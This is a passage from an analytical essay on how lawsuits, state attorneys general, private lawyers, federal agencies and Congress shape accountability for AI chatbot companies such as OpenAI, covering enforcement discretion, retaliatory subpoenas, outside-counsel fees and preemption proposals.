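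Comparing companies could also help show what caused the changes. If companies that had not been sued added the same protections in the same months, publicity or the prospect of new laws would be a more likely cause than lawsuits against individual companies. Meta's first limits show that a company may act without a lawsuit over a chatbot death. But the comparison would be limited because there are only a few large chatbot companies, they copy one another's features, and any of them can respond to a competitor's lawsuit by changing course to avoid its own.

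Comparing what a company did in different places is often a better way to tell whether government pressure caused a change. When Italy blocked ChatGPT's use of personal data in 2023, OpenAI made changes to return to the Italian market, so the order's effect is fairly clear. OpenAI launched its 2025 parental controls for users generally, so we can't tell from who received them whether one state's officials prompted them.

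The law can also discourage a company from making changes while a case is pending. Federal courts generally don't let plaintiffs use a later safety improvement to prove that the earlier product was defective, because companies might otherwise put off repairs. California's Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the state's version of this rule doesn't cover strict liability claims. The Raines may therefore be able to show a jury the parental controls as evidence that OpenAI could have built a safer ChatGPT. OpenAI launched them anyway, so it must have thought waiting would be worse for its users, its reputation or its restructuring.

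## Who controls public enforcement

A family can sue OpenAI if it finds one lawyer willing to take the case, but it can't make an attorney general sue. The attorney general chooses which companies to investigate, how many people to put on each case and when to settle. Courts rarely interfere with a decision not to act. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the US Supreme Court held that judges generally can't review a federal agency's refusal to enforce a law, and state courts usually give attorneys general similar freedom.

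Officials need the freedom to choose which violations to pursue because they can't pursue them all. But that freedom also makes a public case depend on one official's priorities. This matters less for a company like OpenAI, which has users in every state, because any of 50 attorneys general can decide to act.

### Elected attorneys general

Voters elect the attorney general in 43 states. Defenders say that this gives the public some control over enforcement, and that an elected attorney general can pursue a company even if the governor would rather not. Critics say that many attorneys general hope to become governor, and that elected officials prefer famous defendants, announce cases before they have the evidence, and time them for campaigns.

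The timing of the chatbot cases is weak evidence for the critics. Eight states sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, 20 days before the midterm elections, and six of them were electing an attorney general. But 30 of the 50 states were electing one, so a random group of eight would include about five on average. Kentucky and Oregon sued chatbot companies in 2026, when they had no attorney general's race. California had one, but its attorney general, Rob Bonta, didn't sue until 13 days after the vote.

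The criticism fits Florida better. Governor Ron DeSantis appointed James Uthmeier attorney general in February 2025, and Uthmeier was campaigning for a full term when he sued OpenAI. His complaint relies mostly on published sources and includes many paragraphs about Sam Altman's character. Five weeks before the election, he asked the court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without outside guardrails. This suggests that publicity affected what he asked for and when. It doesn't show that his claims are false, and the judge will have to decide them on the evidence, whatever Uthmeier's motives were.

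New York and Colorado reportedly helped lead the multistate investigation of OpenAI. New York's attorney general, Letitia James, was seeking re-election, and Colorado's, Phil Weiser, had launched a campaign for governor. They could have sought publicity by holding a press conference about the June subpoena, but the public learned of it from OpenAI and reporters instead.

The choice of targets doesn't look very partisan either. Seven Republicans and a Democrat brought the October suits, and Democrats in California and Oregon followed. OpenAI's market share makes it an obvious target for both parties. But the parties disagree about new laws. MLex reports that Republican and Democratic legislators are choosing conflicting ways to enforce their states' chatbot rules.

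State lawsuits over national policy are usually much more partisan. In *State Public-Law Litigation in an Age of Polarization*, Lemos and Young point to Republican-led states that challenged the Affordable Care Act and Democratic-led states that challenged President Trump's travel bans. They distinguish "vertical" conflicts, in which states want to set their own policies, from "horizontal" ones, in which groups of states compete to control national policy. They think horizontal conflicts worsen polarisation more. Making OpenAI warn parents in Florida would mainly affect Florida, but stopping it from developing models would affect everyone, including people in states that want the models.

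Elections are also a blunt way to hold an attorney general to account, because voters judge the same person on crime, immigration and abortion, and they usually can't see which investigations the office dropped. But appointed officials are political too. The White House ordered a review of the FTC's old investigations, and new leadership at the agency cancelled the FTC's final order against Rytr.

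### Does the state represent the people who were hurt?

An attorney general sometimes sues to recover money for consumers as well as penalties for the state. Margaret Lemos, a law professor at Duke University, argues in *Aggregate Litigation Goes Public* (2012) that these cases resemble class actions but lack their safeguards. In a class action for damages, a judge must find that the people bringing the case adequately represent the rest of the class. Class members also get notice and a chance to opt out. Consumers may get none of these protections when a state sues on their behalf, yet a court may later rule that the state's settlement ended their claims.

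Suppose a chatbot company overcharged 100,000 subscribers by $100 each, a total of $10 million. The attorney general settles for $2 million and a promise of better safeguards for children. That might be a good deal for the state, but the subscribers have lost $8 million without agreeing to it. Lemos thinks this conflict of interest can be worse than in a class action, because private lawyers at least earn more when their clients do. She concludes that a state's case should bind citizens only if the state represented them adequately. A review in Jotwell, an online journal about legal scholarship, calls her reasoning "fairly unassailable".

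In *Goldilocks and the Class Action*, Hensler (2012), a law professor at Stanford, objects that Lemos provides no data on how many state suits seek money for individuals or how often the state's interests differ from theirs. She doubts that judges would examine attorneys general carefully, since critics already accuse judges of approving bad class settlements. Some state judges are also elected, and the companies they judge may have funded their campaigns.

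Hensler also warns that many settlements would collapse if citizens could still sue afterwards, because a company that settles wants to end the dispute. Lemos had suggested that companies needn't worry when each person's loss is small, since few people would bother to sue. Hensler replies that if these people wouldn't sue anyway, it is hard to say that the state has served them badly. She thinks public suits and class actions are both flawed, but would keep and repair them.

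Lemos's argument matters little to the families in the suicide cases. Their claims are large enough to bring individually, and a state that collects a civil penalty doesn't normally end a family's claim over a death. The argument matters more for small losses such as subscription fees, especially since the states that sued in October asked for damages as well as penalties. Multistate settlements are also a problem because a few states usually negotiate for the rest, so a consumer in Iowa may depend on New York officials she can't vote out.

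### Private lawyers' incentives

Private lawyers also choose cases for reasons that have little to do with the public interest. A lawyer who is paid a share of the winnings wants a badly injured client, clear evidence and a defendant that can pay. A case over a teenager's death, with months of saved chats and OpenAI or Google as the defendant, meets all three conditions. Someone hurt by a small company's chatbot may not find a lawyer. Few lawyers will want a new case against the bankrupt Character.AI, whereas Kentucky can continue its lawsuit to change how the app works.

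A lawyer may also want to settle sooner than is good for the client. Suppose a company offers $2 million to settle, and a trial would cost the law firm $1 million and have a 50% chance of producing a $6 million award. In the table, the firm takes 40% of the settlement or award and pays the trial costs itself.

| | Client's expected share | Firm's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the offer | $1.2 million | $800,000 |
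| Go to trial | $1.8 million | $200,000 |

The client would do better on average at trial, but the firm would make four times as much by settling. The client makes the final decision, and a judge usually has to approve a settlement for a child, but most families rely on their lawyer's advice about what a case is worth. In the coordinated San Francisco cases, the judge appointed lead lawyers who make many of the joint decisions, so each family has even less control.

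Private lawyers also seek publicity, because a shocking complaint brings them new clients and attention from reporters and perhaps an attorney general. Advocacy groups have a different conflict of interest, because they may want a ruling that changes the law when the client would prefer to settle.

The same lawyers can work for both governments and private plaintiffs. The law firm Edelson represents the Tumbler Ridge victims and represented five of the governments that settled with Meta. Its lawyers can use what they learn in one kind of case in the other, but they also have a financial reason to encourage governments to sue.

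### When an investigation is retaliation

An official can use a subpoena to punish a critic. In November 2023 Media Matters, a left-leaning watchdog group, reported that X was showing major companies' advertisements next to antisemitic posts. Four days later, the same day X sued the group, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton opened an investigation under the state's consumer protection law. He called Media Matters a "radical anti-free speech organization" and demanded records of its funding, its reporting on X and its communications with advertisers.

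Media Matters asked a federal court to stop Paxton. To win, it had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that Paxton had acted against it because of that speech, and that his actions would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking. Its staff testified that editors had declined to publish two articles and that the group had cut back its reporting. Paxton didn't dispute that the investigation was retaliatory, but argued that the group couldn't challenge the demand until he asked a court to enforce it.

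The D.C. Circuit rejected that argument in *Media Matters v. Paxton* (2025) and left in place an order blocking the demand. The judges pointed out that Paxton himself had told another court in 2016 that using such a demand to silence a company "harms everyone". They distinguished a 2022 case in which Twitter challenged a similar demand from Paxton and lost. Twitter had described the effects on its speech too vaguely, whereas Media Matters supported its claims with detailed sworn statements.

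The Supreme Court's *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026) concerned an investigation by a Democratic administration. New Jersey's attorney general had subpoenaed an anti-abortion pregnancy centre for 28 categories of documents, including the names, phone numbers and employers of many of its donors. His office had received no complaints from the public about the group. He said he wanted to ask donors whether the group had misled them about its work.

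All nine Supreme Court justices agreed that First Choice could challenge the subpoena in federal court before a state judge enforced it. Justice Neil Gorsuch reasoned that donors would be afraid to give as soon as the state demanded their names. The justices did not decide whether the subpoena was legal, and they sent the case back to the federal appeals court in Philadelphia.

Abolishing elections for attorneys general wouldn't prevent this kind of dispute. Paxton was elected, but New Jersey's attorney general is appointed. The FTC's leaders are appointed too, and Media Matters also sued the FTC over the agency's broad May 2025 demand. According to the ACLU of D.C.'s *Media Matters for America v. Federal Trade Commission*, Judge Sparkle Sooknanan called the case "a straightforward First Amendment violation" and granted a preliminary injunction. The FTC appealed.

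Law firms that defend companies see wider uses for *First Choice*. King & Spalding's *Decision Analysis—First Choice Women's Resource Centers v. Davenport* (2026) calls the decision a "potentially powerful tool" for anyone who receives a subpoena that burdens protected rights. Kelley Drye's *Supreme Court Unanimously Limits State AG's Subpoena Power Over Donor Information* also suggests that it may matter beyond nonprofits.

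OpenAI would probably struggle to use these decisions against a demand for records of its suicide tests, because those records concern a product's safety and *First Choice* relies on a long line of cases about donors and members. An official's harsh words about OpenAI wouldn't be enough without evidence that he was punishing the company for its speech. METR, the nonprofit that the FTC is examining, would have a better argument if the agency demanded its donors' names.

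This protection could also let a company with a plausible free speech argument delay a legitimate investigation by suing. First Choice received its subpoena in 2023, and in 2026 the courts were still deciding whether it could bring its case.

Private litigants can misuse demands for documents too. In 2025, while defending itself against Elon Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI subpoenaed several nonprofits that had criticised it. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at Encode, one of the nonprofits, said OpenAI had asked for his private messages about the bill that became SB 53. OpenAI said it wanted to find out whether Musk was funding its critics.

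### Staff, budgets and outside lawyers

The FTC had about 1,300 employees in 2024. For 2026 it asked Congress for a budget of about $384 million, which would fund 1,100 employees, who also have to enforce competition law across most of the economy. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, OpenAI takes in that amount of revenue in three and a half days.

State consumer protection offices are much smaller, and some have only a few lawyers to cover everything from car dealers to roofing scams. One case with millions of documents could occupy such an office for years. This is an important reason for states to work together.

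Some offices rely on the money they recover in cases. Washington state's consumer protection division, for example, pays for most of its work this way. That funding protects it from a hostile legislature but also gives officials a reason to prefer cases that bring in money over ones that would only change a product.

A state can also hire a private law firm for a share of the recovery, as many did in the tobacco litigation of the 1990s. *After Class* (Gilles and Friedman, 2012) argues for wider use of this arrangement. In 2011, the Supreme Court let companies use arbitration clauses to block class actions. These clauses generally don't bind the state, so a firm that can no longer bring a class action can do similar work for an attorney general. Gilles and Friedman acknowledge that the fees create political risks, but think the gains for consumers and state budgets could be substantial.

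In the tobacco cases, arbitrators awarded $3.3 billion in fees to the private lawyers who had represented Texas. *Lawyers Create Big Paydays by Coaxing Attorneys General to Sue* (Lipton, 2014), a New York Times investigation, described how private firms bring ready-made cases to attorneys general and donate to their campaigns. When an official hires a donor, voters will find it hard to tell whether the official chose the best firm available.

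Two kinds of rule reduce this problem, and the first limits the fee. Florida allows outside lawyers up to 25% of the first $10 million they recover and lower rates on larger amounts, and it caps the total fee at $50 million. On a recovery of $200 million, they could take at most $13.5 million, or about 7%, compared with $80 million for a lawyer charging a private client 40%.

The second kind of rule keeps public officials in charge. In *County of Santa Clara v. Superior Court* (2010), California's highest court allowed local governments to pay private firms a share of any recovery in a lawsuit over lead paint, but only if government lawyers controlled the case and decided whether to settle. This requirement works only if the government has enough experienced lawyers to supervise the firm, and governments often hire outside firms because they have too few such lawyers.

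### The president's order on state AI laws

The federal government can also try to take powers away from the states. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order calling for one national AI policy instead of 50 state ones. He told the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws and withhold some federal broadband money from states that have them. He also asked for a bill that would override many state AI laws but leave child safety laws alone.

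The order can't cancel a state law by itself. An agency's rules can override state law if Congress has given the agency the power to make them, but Congress has passed no general AI law that clearly gives any agency this power. The privacy group EPIC is right that no president can cancel state AI laws, but its claim that no agency can do so is slightly too broad (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026).

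The task force therefore needs to persuade judges. One argument in the order is that state AI laws unconstitutionally interfere with trade between states. The Supreme Court made that argument harder to win in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023), when it upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though farmers raise most of those pigs outside California. A rule about chatbots sold to Californians seems similar.

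The main court fight so far has been over Colorado, which Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* calls "the test case". In 2024, Colorado passed a law to prevent AI systems from discriminating in decisions such as hiring and lending. In April 2026 xAI sued to block it, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, arguing that the law itself required unequal treatment. The following month, Colorado's legislature replaced the law with a narrower one. The federal government thus helped pressure a state without winning a ruling. But its discrimination argument wouldn't work against a rule requiring chatbots to disclose that they are machines.

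No court appears to have struck down a companion chatbot law at the task force's request. Not all administration officials seem to want the states to stop. FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson told MLex that he had "respect" for Florida's suit against OpenAI. In November 2026 the Justice Department created another task force, to coordinate its own criminal and civil enforcement involving AI (Dille, 2026, *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*). Companies could eventually face enforcement from that task force too.

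### What Congress could take away

Congress can override state laws, but it has repeatedly failed to agree on how. The House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws in May 2025, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it. A Republican effort to win support for similar language that November, described in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025), also failed.

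On 4 June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft of the Great American AI Act. It would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Leading AI companies would also face audits twice a year. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

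That same month, the White House and Congress discussed a trade in which Congress would override some state AI laws and pass child safety legislation, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Preemption Talks* (2026).

| Proposal | State laws written for AI | General consumer protection law | Tort claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| House ban, May 2025 | Most blocked for ten years | Probably kept if a state treated AI like other products | Probably kept on the same terms |
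| Executive order, December 2025 | None cancelled directly, but the task force can challenge them | Mostly unaffected | Unaffected |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws on developing models blocked for three years | Probably kept | Probably kept |
| Child safety trade, June 2026 | Some blocked | Unknown, since there was no text | Unknown |

The June draft threatens SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act most clearly, because both regulate how developers manage risks from their models. Laws that require chatbots to show reminders or refer suicidal users to help would be more likely to survive, because they regulate how a finished product behaves. Tech Times' headline about freezing "consumer protections" is therefore probably too broad. Florida, Kentucky and the eight states that sued in October rely mainly on general consumer protection law, and the Raines mainly on tort law.

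Small differences in wording could change this. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), the Supreme Court held that a widower could bring a tort claim over a boat motor without a propeller guard, even though a statute barred states from enforcing their own boat safety "law or regulation". In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Court held that a ban on extra state "requirements" for medical devices blocked many injury claims. If Congress barred state "requirements" for developing AI models, OpenAI could argue that the ban covers the Raines' claim that the company tested GPT-4o too little.

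None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. Bullis counts dozens of AI bills in the two chambers (*Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, 2026). McDaniel found members more willing to regulate AI, though perhaps not quickly (*Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, 2026). In April the Senate Judiciary Committee unanimously approved a bill to keep minors off companion chatbots, but MLex reports that members acknowledged it would struggle to pass.

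Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the states' differing laws to survive but thinks the change in control could lead to a federal standard and tougher oversight. It would matter most to the states whether that standard set a minimum, which they could exceed, or a maximum.
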